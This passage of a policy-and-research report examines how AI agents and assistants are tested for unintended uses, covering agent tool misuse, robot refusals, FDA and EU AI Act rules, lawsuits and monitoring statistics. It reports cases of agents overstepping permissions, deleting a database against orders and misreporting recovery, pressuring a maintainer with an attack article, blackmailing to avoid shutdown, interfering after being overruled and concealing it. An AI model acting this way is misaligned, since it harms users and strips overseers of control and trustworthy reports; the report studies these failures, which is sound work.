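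On the plainest requests, Llama 3.1 70B broke or tried to break the transfer rules 63% of the time when it had the transfer tool, while Mistral 7B never did. Yu and colleagues describe both models as fully compliant in text, but in their results Mistral gave advice that violated the policy in response to up to 18% of some kinds of text-only prompt. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because a model can't make a forbidden transfer without a transfer tool. The Llama result is still better evidence than Gupta and colleagues' work that access to a tool can itself cause the change in behavior, at least in one older model.

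In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six more capable models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All six sometimes refused in words while making the forbidden tool call. Most of the harmful prompts used tricks meant to get past a model's safeguards, so the headline rates don't apply to ordinary users. But 3.8% of the 3,887 legitimate requests also led to a forbidden call. The rate was 0% for Claude and 14% for DeepSeek V3.2. When asked only to check one server setting, DeepSeek looked it up and then requested the server's entire configuration, which could include passwords.

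Cartagena and Teixeira count these cases as false alarms of their scoring rules, and some probably were. The DeepSeek example looks more like a real overreach, of a kind that tests of harmful requests would not reveal. It also shows how much the instructions matter. When the researchers told models to call tools proactively, the rate on legitimate requests rose from 1.8% to 7.7%. A company that wants a more useful agent might well add such an instruction after the safety tests.

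A model can also look safe just because it rarely uses its tools. In Gupta and colleagues' study, Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but all of those calls were unsafe. It called a tool on 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. If a customer adjusted such a model to use its tools more reliably, it could lose its good safety score.

### Do refusal tests measure the wrong thing?

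Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that refusal is the wrong measure for agents altogether. A defamatory paragraph is harmful because of what it contains, no matter who asked for it, so a model can prevent the harm by declining to write it. A command to delete user 7731 contains nothing harmful. It does harm if the person who gave the task had no right to have that user deleted, or never asked for it. Li and Zhao write auth(a) for the authority that an action a uses and A for the authority that the user granted. The action oversteps when

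auth(a) ⊈ A,

that is, when it uses any authority outside A.

A standard refusal test records only whether the request was malicious and whether the model refused. Suppose two agents are asked to tidy one folder, and one uses a tool that can change only that folder while the other uses a tool that can change the whole account. Both complied with a harmless request, so both get the same full score. Li and Zhao cite research in which agents handling ordinary requests often chose the broader tool, partly because it required fewer details from them. The agents used the least authority they needed throughout the task in fewer than 15% of requests.

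Li and Zhao are right that refusal tests miss this kind of error. Users may miss it too, because the folder is tidy and nothing seems wrong. But Li and Zhao also conclude that training can't make an agent's actions safe, because the text the agent reads doesn't show what authority it has been given.

The best reply is that the text often does contain the information a model needs. The user in the healthcare example admitted to skipping the access request, and the bank's instructions stated the $1,000 limit. The models failed to act on this information, and training can make them better at doing so. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, trained small models to refuse harmful requests in plain text. In three cases where a model could still use its web tool normally, it also made fewer unsafe calls, though it still made some. Training on actions can help too. In *Beyond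 Task Completion* (2026), an agent that operates a computer avoided 66% of attacks in a safety test when its training included 81 examples of refusing to continue, and 13% without them.

A check outside the model also needs a record of what each user may do, and somebody has to write it. Li and Zhao themselves list this as an unsolved problem for open-ended tasks. Their argument still holds for part of the problem, because no training can help a model distinguish a doctor from a receptionist if both type the same sentence from the same account.

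### Two accidents in ordinary use

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly told him that it couldn't restore the data. Lemkin posted the exchange online, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

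The Replit accident supports both sides of the argument about authority. Lemkin had given the agent a written limit, so it had the information that Li and Zhao expect to be missing. But its permissions allowed the deletion, and a lock on the live database would have prevented it whether or not the agent followed his instruction. The same command would have done almost no harm in a test copy of the database.

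In the other case, an agent caused harm by publishing on the web, which it was able and apparently allowed to do. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent running on OpenClaw, software that gives an AI model broad permissions for personal use. The agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. When a volunteer who maintains the library rejected the change, the agent published an article attacking him personally, to pressure him into reversing the decision. A check on permissions alone might have allowed the article, since an agent with a blog has permission to post. The harm was in the text, so refusing to write it would have been the right response.

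### Does safety training carry over in newer models?

Developers can train newer models specifically for work as agents, so results from old open models may not apply to them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic came to do this. It reports that nearly all of the training meant to make Claude 4 harmless consisted of chats without tools, which had been enough when people mostly used the models for chat, but not for agents. In fictional dilemmas where they could act through tools, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

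Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an agent resisting temptation in dilemmas like those in the test, and its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained why the agent resisted, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with roughly three times as much data. But training on cases like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate audits, so a low score after such training may show only that the model has learned to handle that kind of test.

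The researchers got much better results by training the model on chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. The assistant has no tools in these chats and faces no dilemma itself. Yet this training lowered misbehaviour on the agent test as much as the largest set of test-like examples did, with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better on a broader audit. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to ordinary safety training also helped a little, even though the model never needed the tools.

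Safety learned in chat can carry over to actions, but this seems to depend on what the chats teach, and a developer can't find out without testing the actions. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on older Claude models. Anthropic has since used the methods on every model released from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards and seen improvements, but it has no systematic evidence on how well they work as models grow. The main test also covers only a few dramatic kinds of misconduct, not ordinary mistakes such as opening the wrong patient's file.

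Other recent results are mixed. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had models read documents about how they should behave before the usual alignment training (training to make a model act as its developers intend), which substantially reduced misconduct by agents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested a related method and found that documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI made no substantial difference to realistic tests of chat and agents. The two studies used different documents and models, so one result doesn't refute the other.

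The clearest evidence that the problem persists in recent models comes from robots. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, on five unsafe tasks. Most sound like ordinary household requests. For example, a user asks the robot to put a can on the burner, but the can contains compressed air and could explode.

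| How the model took part | Refused |
|---|---|
| A user asked it for step-by-step instructions | 73% |
| It controlled a simulated robot arm, using camera images | 19% |
| The same, with a list of the objects on the table | 18% |
| It controlled a real robot arm, using camera images (six models) | 18% |

The models refused no more often when given a list of the objects, so trouble recognizing the compressed-air can on camera does not seem to explain why they complied. In the 174 real runs in which a model complied with the burner request, it never mentioned pressure, explosion or fire, although the same models named these dangers in text. The models also seldom reconsidered once they had begun, as only 12 of 214 safety refusals came partway through a task.

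The robot study has only five tasks, each with a single wording, so 18% is not a general refusal rate for robots. One of the tasks was to stab a doll, which many people would consider harmless, and both Claude models gave instructions for it in every text trial where a user asked. Still, these limitations can't easily explain the size of the drop on the dangerous household tasks. The drop also matters for users who mean no harm, because someone who hasn't noticed the label on a can is relying on the robot to check it.

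Tests of agents on other kinds of misconduct show large differences between models, even between versions from the same company. Lynch and colleagues simulated an AI company where the agent had objected to an experiment and been overruled, and counted how often it then interfered without permission. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of 20 runs, Opus 4.7 in 2 and Opus 4.8 in 5, though all three always told the team. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19. Twenty runs of one scenario are too few to rank the models, but they are a good reason not to assume that one version's result holds for the next. An agent that does well on such a test could also still make a harmful mistake, such as deleting the wrong database.

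### Do models take more care when the stakes look real?

Agents could offset some of these problems by being more careful when more is at risk. In tests with artificial penalties, models often did not answer more cautiously as the penalty rose, but a quiz penalty is very different from a physical hazard such as a hot burner, so the results may not carry over.

Some results suggest that models are more cautious when they can act. When Sun and colleagues told models in text that they were controlling a robot and asked for their plan, the models refused 84% of the time, compared with 73% when a user asked for instructions. In 69 trials, a model refused to stab the doll before moving the real arm, and in 35 of those it gave as its reason that the doll might be a real infant. GPT-6 Astra also refused half of its toaster trials when it controlled the real arm's joints directly, because it couldn't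 verify that the toaster was unplugged, but it never did this in simulation. However, the extra caution in text disappeared when the models had to move the arm, and most of them put the can on the burner.

Urgent requests had opposite effects on the two models that Yu and colleagues tested. When they presented a transfer as a high-stakes emergency, Llama's violations fell from 63% to 12%, while Mistral's rose from 0% to 18%. The emergency prompts may have differed from the plain ones in other ways, so the stakes may not explain the whole change. Still, a company that had tested only Llama would have wrongly concluded that urgency reduces Mistral's violations too.

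Jiang and Tang found that agents became less careful under pressure. They set tasks in which the agent could reach the user's goal only by breaking a rule. For example, flights might be banned when only a flight could meet the deadline. Agents tended to break the rule and justify this as necessary to help the user, when they should have explained that the task was impossible. Models with stronger reasoning did so more readily. This may be the most worrying result for higher-stakes use, because a hospital or a bank is likely to give an agent many tasks with deadlines and serious consequences.

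An agent that recognises high stakes may also exceed its authority to prevent harm. In one simulation by Lynch and colleagues, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a founder who was closing his company and hiding a payment to himself. In one run, it discovered the hidden payment, passed details to a lawyer and warned investors, although the founder had told it to stop taking actions. Many people would approve of this, but they might feel differently if the agent had misread the accounts.

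Testers also worry that models behave well only because they suspect a test. In the simulated AI company, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept its interference secret in 11 of its 20 runs, while ten of the other eleven models never did. Gemini interfered secretly in 7 of the 12 runs in which it remarked that it might be in a test, and in 4 of the other 8. These runs gave no sign that suspicion made it behave better, but they are far too few to settle the question. A model may also suspect a test without writing so. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce misconduct, so the rates don't show how often it happens in real offices.

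Simulations are generally a weak basis for predicting real behaviour. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of AI systems released up to mid-2025 and rated none of them high on external validity. Sun and colleagues checked their simulation by running the same tasks on a physical arm. Overall, the models refused about as often on the real arm as in simulation when they told it where to move its grippers, and somewhat more often when they controlled its joints (41% on the real arm, 31% in simulation).

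## Who has to test a system for a use its maker did not intend?

Researchers voluntarily ran most of the tests of medical advice, legal research and agents described so far, often after people had begun to rely on the systems. In the US and the EU, a company's legal duty to test a product for a particular use depends mainly on what the company says the product is for. People can therefore use a general-purpose assistant for a serious task that nobody has a duty to test it for.

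### The comparison with off-label drugs

In the US, a company that wants to sell a new drug must first show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective for a stated use. Once it is on sale, doctors may prescribe it for something else if they judge that it suits the patient. The company generally may not promote that other use, which gives it a reason to pay for a new trial. Similar rules cover medical devices.

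These rules rely on protections that a general-purpose assistant usually lacks. A doctor who prescribes off-label has examined the patient and can lose their licence for prescribing carelessly, but someone who asks ChatGPT about a headache has no such doctor. The doctor can also consult the drug's label, which has no equivalent for an assistant. Drug companies must report serious harms to the FDA, whereas an AI company may never learn that a user got worse.

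The comparison works better for professionals. A lawyer who does research with a chat assistant is a lot like the prescribing doctor, because the lawyer is licensed, answers to a court and can look up every case the assistant cites. But the lawyer has no equivalent of a drug label to show what the assistant was tested for.

The ban on promoting unapproved uses is harder to apply to AI systems. A drug company can comply by not mentioning other uses, but the maker of a general-purpose assistant markets it as useful for many tasks, and inviting users to ask it anything promotes every use without naming any.

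### Intended use in US device law

US law defines a medical device partly as an article "intended for use in the diagnosis" of disease, or in its treatment or prevention. The same chat software can therefore be a device or not, depending on its intended use. In January 2026 the FDA revised two nonbinding guidance documents that explain how it makes this distinction.

The first, the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), covers low-risk products that their makers intend only for general health. The FDA doesn't plan to check whether these products are medical devices, or to enforce its rules on labelling, reports of harm and review before sale. A maker may claim that its product helps with weight-loss goals, but not that it treats an eating disorder. The FDA adds that being covered by the policy doesn't show that a product is safe or effective.

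The FDA defines "low risk" narrowly here, by asking whether the product pierces the skin, sits inside the body or uses something like a laser. It acknowledges that a workout tracker can be inaccurate, but counts the tracker as low risk if the maker makes no claims about disease. A weight-loss app could qualify in the same way and still give someone with anorexia the target that Tessa gave Sharon Maxwell. The category depends much more on the maker's claims and the technology than on who might act on a wrong number.

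The second document, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), concerns software that helps with medical decisions. Congress exempted some of this software in 2016, on four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from medical information, such as symptoms or clinical guidelines. It must make its recommendations to a health professional. The professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

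Here the FDA does consider how urgent a decision is. It doesn't intend to enforce device rules on a program that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk from facts such as blood pressure and smoking. If the same program predicts an event within the next 24 hours, the FDA will oversee it as a device. Elsewhere in the guidance, it explains that a professional is unlikely to have time to review the reasons for an urgent recommendation. For exempt software, it also recommends stating the intended users and patients and how the developer validated the product, which is close to the information on a drug label.

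The exemption covers only advice to professionals. According to the FDA, software that gives medical recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. Taken literally, that could include a chat assistant that tells someone with chest pain to go to hospital.

The FDA has not treated general-purpose assistants that way. When it released the guidance, then-commissioner Marty Makary said of products like ChatGPT and Google that "we're not going to outrun that lion", as MeriTalk reports. He said the agency wouldn't shut down such a service over one inaccurate result. He also said, according to Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*, that companies can provide information without FDA regulation unless they claim that something is medical grade. He made these remarks in a television interview, and the FDA now has an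 acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas. Still, the remarks match how the agency has behaved better than the definition does.

### What "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" achieves

OpenAI uses these words about ChatGPT Health, which it says supports medical care rather than replacing it. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, users can connect their medical records to the service, as they can with Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare.

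Such a statement is evidence of what the maker intends, but it doesn't settle the question. Two student authors argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA can also consider a product's design, how the company distributes it and what the company knows about how people use it. OpenAI knows that people ask ChatGPT about their symptoms. The students argue that if OpenAI builds nothing to stop people from using ChatGPT Health for diagnosis, then diagnosis is part of the intended use.

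They are probably right that the FDA could disregard the disclaimer. But their argument would also apply to nearly every general-purpose assistant, and perhaps to search engines, because their makers all know that people look up symptoms. It would also give companies a reason to make their assistants refuse medical questions, including those from people who would otherwise ask nobody. For now, the disclaimer doesn't make wrong answers any less harmful, but it gives OpenAI a good argument that device law doesn't cover it and gives the FDA an easy reason not to apply that law.

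The FDA has begun to reconsider. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which ranks a product's functions on two scales. The first is how independently the function acts, from giving information to treating a patient without supervision. The second is how much harm would follow from relying on a wrong output. In the examples collected in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low on the second scale, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department ranks high, though both only provide information.

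Disclaimers may matter less under this approach. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, interprets the FDA's view as being that adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make advice less directive. But Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) says the agency is still considering this question. The FDA is also looking at whole conversations, because a chat can begin with general information and end by telling the patient what to do. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* adds that advice to patients might be considered riskier than the same advice to doctors, because patients may be less able to judge it.

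Under the paper's approach, the company that sells the device would have to test the finished product, not just the model inside it. The model's developer could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about training data and known failures in healthcare, which device companies could then cite, but the FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out a more basic gap. The FDA's paper doesn't explain how a company should specify what a product with such varied outputs is supposed to do, and without that specification the company has nothing to test the product against.

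None of this is policy yet, as the FDA states that its paper is neither draft nor final guidance. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that the FDA's paper drew hundreds of comments. The ranking would also apply only to devices, so it would not cover an assistant that falls outside the definition of a device.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act also starts from the maker's stated purpose. Article 3 defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider (roughly, the maker) intends, as specified in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The same article defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside that purpose but that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. The word "misuse" is misleading, because the definition also covers people acting in good faith.

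Article 9 requires a provider to assess the risks of foreseeable misuse, but only if its system is already classed as high-risk. The Act classes systems as high-risk largely by their intended purpose, and the areas it lists include hiring, credit and law enforcement. If a company makes a general-purpose chatbot and doesn't intend it for any of these areas, Article 9 doesn't require the company to test what happens when people use it for them anyway. Separate rules require makers of general-purpose models to document them and, for the most capable models, to evaluate large-scale risks. Those evaluations wouldn't normally show whether a model ranks job applicants fairly.

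Article 25 is meant to close part of this gap. Anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties for it. Suppose an employer gives a general chatbot a folder of CVs and has it rank the applicants:

| Step | What the Act provides |
|---|---|
| The use | The list of high-risk uses includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates |
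| The maker's position | If it never offered the chatbot for hiring, it had no high-risk duties for that use |
| The employer's position | By changing the purpose, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system |
| New duties | Managing risks, testing accuracy, keeping technical documentation, arranging human oversight and assessing conformity before use |
| The maker's help | It must supply information and technical access, unless it clearly ruled out changing the system into a high-risk one |

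The exception in the last row makes a disclaimer more powerful in the EU than in the US. A maker that rules out high-risk uses in its terms does not have to help an employer who ignores those terms. The employer then has all the duties of a provider but may know very little about how the maker trained or tested the model.

It is also unclear when an employer has "changed" a system's purpose. A firm that builds a permanent tool to rank every applicant very likely has. A manager who pastes three CVs into the system one afternoon is a harder case. An applicant who loses the job this way is no better off than one rejected by the firm's tool, but the Act defines the purpose by the maker's documents, and the manager has not changed those.

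Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. Whether the employer owes these duties in December 2026 therefore depends on if and how the postponement is adopted, but laws against discrimination in hiring apply either way.

The Act defines a deployer as someone who uses an AI system under their own authority, but excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A woman who asks a chatbot about her own chest pain therefore has no duty under the Act to test it.

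### What providers' terms prohibit

AI companies also limit use through their terms. In October 2025 OpenAI changed its policies to prohibit "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional is involved, according to Engadget's *Never use ChatGPT for these five tasks*.

Engadget takes this to restrict people from seeking medical advice from ChatGPT, but the quoted words do not go that far. That reading is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI launching a health service three months after the change and saying that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. The rule makes more sense if it is aimed at businesses that use ChatGPT to give other people medical or legal advice without involving a professional.

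That much health traffic suggests that OpenAI doesn't enforce the rule when ordinary people ask about their own health. Enforcement would be difficult anyway, because "What does this rash look like?" may be a request for general information or for a personal diagnosis, and the company can't tell whether the user will show the answer to a doctor. A term that the company can't or won't enforce mostly affects who pays after something goes wrong. Some US states have passed laws on particular uses, and Illinois, Nevada and Maine prohibit AI from delivering therapy.

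### The lawsuits

Several families have asked US courts to hold AI companies responsible for uses that the companies say they didn't intend. The most relevant new case concerns Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026. Courts have not yet ruled on the claims in that case.

Her parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 27 October. They allege that GPT-4o made a plan for her to stop taking her seizure medicine within about 25 days without a doctor's approval, and encouraged her to hide this from her doctors. The medical examiner recorded the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026) reports that The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages and found that she had expressed concern about reducing the medicine at least 158 times. The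 complaint says that she had used ChatGPT since 2023 for things like relationship advice and insurance questions. If so, her use escalated gradually, and no single step would have prompted anyone to ask for a new test.

OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" but said that Wan had used an older model that is no longer available, and that newer ones are better at recognising when someone needs urgent help. EURweb's *OpenAI Sued After Seattle Woman With Epilepsy Dies Following ChatGPT Medication Advice* reports that the company also said ChatGPT is "not a substitute for medical care". The family replies that OpenAI already knew the older model's weaknesses. In October 2025 the company reported that GPT-5 handled emotional reliance and self-harm more safely, but it kept GPT-4o in the consumer app until 13 February, the day after Wan died.

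The family's lawyers also rely on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for how its models should behave. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains that the rulebook bars models from reproducing copyrighted text, a rule users can't override, while its guidance on regulated medical advice has lower authority. The lawyers argue that OpenAI could have barred advice on prescription drugs just as firmly. The copyright rule is good evidence that such a limit was technically possible, but weaker evidence that a total ban would be safer, because a model that refused to discuss prescriptions at all might also fail to warn someone against stopping an epilepsy drug.

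Other suits make similar claims. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that he first used ChatGPT for homework, then came to confide in it, and that it validated his suicidal thoughts (The San Francisco Standard's *Family blames Sam Altman, ChatGPT for teen son’s suicide* (2025)). OpenAI denies responsibility and has pointed to safeguards such as referrals to crisis helplines. Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking care for dizziness and other symptoms before he suffered a life-threatening pulmonary embolism.

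Much may depend on whether courts treat a chatbot as a product or as a service that provides information. In *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?*, Sen says a growing number of lawsuits raise this question. US product-liability cases often depend on whether the maker could have foreseen a use, even one it advised against. If courts apply that standard, a company with millions of health conversations in its logs will find it hard to argue that such use was unforeseeable. Sen also notes that a disclaimer doesn't settle whether the design was reasonable, and that a bad outcome doesn't prove negligence.

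Organisations that offer a chatbot to the public can be liable as well. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him and that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website. A Canadian tribunal rejected both arguments and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, this was a small-claims decision that doesn't bind US courts, but the tribunal needed hardly any new law to reach it.

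### Are "high-stakes" uses too hard to define?

Laws like the AI Act assume that someone can sort uses by their stakes in advance. Relins and Birks (2026) doubt this is possible in policing in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*. An AI summary of an incident report can look like routine paperwork, but a supervisor may later use it to decide whether a child is at risk. They argue that the stakes depend on where an output goes within the organisation and are not a fixed property of the tool.

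Routine uses can also cause more harm in total than high-stakes ones. Suppose a police force uses AI for 500,000 routine summaries a year, of which 1 in 50,000 leads to a severe error, and for 1,000 decisions it calls high-stakes, of which 1 in 500 does. The summaries cause ten severe errors a year and the decisions cause two. A rule that required testing only for the high-stakes decisions would miss most of the harm. The summaries are also much harder to test. By the rule of three, showing that their severe-error rate is below 1 in 50,000 takes 150,000 cases without a failure, compared with 1,500 to show that the rate for the decisions is below 1 in 500.

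This objection applies to the AI Act. Article 6 exempts some systems in the listed areas if they perform only a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment, as long as they don't profile people. A tool that summarises incident reports might qualify for the exemption, even though the supervisor's decision depends on the summary.

Relins and Birks would treat all policing as high-stakes and pause operational use of general-purpose AI until there is evidence for each kind of task. That avoids arguments about the threshold, but it would also hold back uses with little potential for harm, and a force with a limited budget would still have to decide what to test first. Their objection is stronger against lists of uses that nobody revisits than against asking who relies on each output and for what, and asking again when the answer changes. A force could do that for its incident summaries,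 though it would take continual work.

### Makers, deployers and users

The argument for making makers responsible is that they can see how use is changing across millions of people and can fix a fault for all of them at once. If the maker runs a test, thousands of clinics also don't have to repeat it. But a maker can't test every use, and Wang and colleagues argue that rules aimed at general-purpose models end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Writing children's stories and drafting legal documents share little except technical properties such as the model's size, which are little help in predicting harm. Wang and colleagues would instead regulate particular uses and everyone in the chain who affects the risk.

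Deployers, the organisations that use a system, know what they are using it for and decide what it may do. They can test it on their own cases, as Reynolds's law firm did with its memos. Only they can see some failures. For example, a bank's chatbot might reply politely to a customer who types "I dispute this transaction" but never pass the message on. Every sentence the chatbot wrote may be accurate, and the customer may still miss a legal deadline. The Mondaq analysis points out that no measure of invented facts would detect this.

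Many deployers lack the skill or money to test well. Relins and Birks argue that findings about general-purpose AI transfer poorly from one setting to another, so a police force that takes safety seriously has to do original research. They want an independent national body to produce the evidence. A small clinic has a similar problem, but it could at least check a few hundred of its own cases, which is enough to detect common failures.

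Users often know the stakes best. For example, when a forager asks an AI system to identify a mushroom from a photograph, only the forager knows that they plan to eat it. This is a good reason to expect professionals to check what they rely on, as courts already expect of lawyers. But it doesn't justify making the public responsible for testing, because one person sees too few answers to estimate an error rate and often can't recognise a wrong one.

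It would be sensible for makers to test the serious uses they can see in their logs, and for deployers to test their own uses with information that makers must provide. When someone at home asks a chatbot about symptoms, the company that runs the chatbot is the only deployer. Only that company can test this use on a useful scale, but under present US practice it can largely avoid a duty to do so by stating that it doesn't intend the use.

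## How can testing keep up with changes in use?

A company that runs a public chatbot can't retest it for every new use, so it has to choose which conversations to examine and which changes should prompt a new test. Hospitals and law firms face the same choices, but they have fewer conversations to examine and usually less access to the system.

### Monitoring uses by their consequences

Sorting conversations by topic, as OpenAI does for its Signals data, reveals little about the stakes. Comparing insurance plans and stopping an epilepsy drug are both health topics, and a question about whether a mushroom is edible may be classed as cooking. A company can also have a model label conversations by how much harm a wrong answer would do if the user acted on it, and whether that harm could be undone. If the share of severe and irreversible cases rises, the company should investigate, even if the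 mix of topics hasn't changed.

The labelling takes little extra work, since companies already run classifiers on their traffic. Checking the labels is harder because people would have to read private conversations.

The main weakness is that the company can't see what users do with an answer. The assistant could ask someone who sends a mushroom photograph whether they plan to eat it, and the company could contact volunteers a week later to find out what they did. But volunteers may differ from other users, and those who came to harm may be the least likely to reply. A clinic can also compare the advice with what happened to its patients.

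The company also has to decide which uses to count. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, point out that an audit may cover only use "within reason", and that nobody has settled what this means. If the company first filters out every use it didn't intend, it may discard the conversations in which the stakes have risen.

### When operating data counts as an evaluation

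Records of ordinary use are good for spotting problems, but they aren't enough to support a company's claim that a system is safe or better than another. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with driverless cars. Companies testing these cars in California had to report mileage and "disengagements", the occasions when the automated driving stopped or a person took over. Each company chose its own vehicles and routes, so a company with a worse car could report fewer disengagements if it drove on easier roads. US crash reports have a different gap, because they don't include the miles driven.

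A study of Waymo's cars compared their crashes over 7.14 million miles with benchmarks for human drivers. The result applies only to similar roads and conditions, and Waymo itself held the mileage data.

Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", in which evaluators begin with the claim and then set out what evidence would support it. For the claim that a new health assistant misses fewer emergencies than the old one, it might look like this:

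| Part of the contract | What the company would specify |
|---|---|
| Capability | Recommending emergency care when a case requires it, which is different from pleasing the user |
| Exposure | How many people described an emergency to each assistant |
| Domain | The countries, languages and age groups that the claim covers |
| Capture | How the company learns about a missed emergency, and which ones it would never hear about |
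| Governance | Who holds the data, who chose the comparison and who else can check it |

A count of complaints would not show how much a system was used or what share of its failures was reported. The proposal is conceptual, and cars are its only worked example, but one practical lesson carries over easily to other systems. A company has to decide before launch what to record, because it often can't reconstruct missing information later.

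Changes in use also make it hard to compare models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes one solution, which is to have different models continue the same past conversations, with identifying details removed. This holds the questions constant, so any difference comes from the models. But an old set of conversations can't show that people have begun to ask about something else, so the company has to keep adding recent ones.

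### Sampling serious cases more heavily

Suppose serious cases make up 0.5% of an assistant's traffic, and specialists review 2,000 random conversations. They would see about 10 serious cases. Even if the assistant handled all 10 well, its failure rate on serious cases could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If the specialists instead reviewed 1,000 serious cases and found no failures, that upper limit would fall to about 0.3%.

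Now suppose they review 1,000 serious and 1,000 ordinary conversations, and find 20 failures among the serious ones and 5 among the rest. Dividing 25 by 2,000 gives 1.25%, but that overstates the failure rate of the whole service, because serious cases make up half the sample and only 0.5% of the traffic. Each group's rate has to count in proportion to its share of traffic:

failure rate = 0.005 × (20/1,000) + 0.995 × (5/1,000) ≈ 0.51%

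The same weights give the expected loss. If a serious failure costs 1,000 units and an ordinary one costs 1,

expected loss = 0.005 × 0.02 × 1,000 + 0.995 × 0.005 × 1 ≈ 0.105 units per conversation.

Serious failures are 2% of all failures here but account for 95% of the loss. The specialists review half as many ordinary conversations, so their estimates for those are somewhat less precise, but they learn far more about where the harm comes from.

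At five minutes each, specialists would need 83 hours to review 1,000 serious cases. Only one conversation in 200 is serious, so finding those cases by reading at random would take about nine years of full-time work. A model therefore has to pick them out first, and it will miss some. If it flags 80% of serious cases, the specialists won't see the other 20%, which make up 0.1% of traffic. A random sample of 2,000 unflagged conversations would contain about two of these missed cases.

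The cases the model misses may also be unusually dangerous. For example, a student might mention halfway through a chat about exams that she has stopped taking her medication. Searching for drug names or following up users' complaints will find some of these cases and give a rough idea of how many the model misses, though a case that is hard for one method to spot may be hard for the others too.

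### What should prompt a new test?

Some changes are easy to recognise, so an organisation can agree in advance that each of them requires a new test. A clinic's list might include these:

| Change | What to test |
|---|---|
| The assistant takes on a new role | Its answers to a sample of the new requests, scored by what errors now cost |
| It gains a new permission | Its actions with that permission, in a copy of the real system |
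| Staff stop reviewing its output | The output as it was before staff corrected it |
| The clinic moves a decision threshold | Decisions on stored cases at the new threshold |
| The maker updates the model | The most serious cases from all earlier tests |

Some changes in use don't require a full set of new tests. If a clinic's AI assistant gets 2% of letters wrong and a reviewer catches 80% of those, 0.4% of the letters sent are wrong. If the clinic then removes the reviewer, the error rate rises fivefold to 2%. A clinic that kept the uncorrected letters from its earlier test can calculate this in an afternoon.

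Moving a threshold can change what happens to a great many people, even though it looks like a minor adjustment. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested clinical prediction models on several sets of patient data. Shifting the threshold changed up to 49% of the decisions in data from US hospitals and up to 64% in a national health survey. These were the largest effects found, and the survey no longer included the questions on blood pressure and cholesterol. Still, the hospital model had easily passed a test of whether its output stayed stable when the same facts were recorded in a different format, and that result would have given no warning about the threshold.

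A system should also be tested when it moves to a new site. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite the health software company Epic's widely known sepsis-warning system, which had passed internal benchmarks. When outside researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Epic has since revised it.

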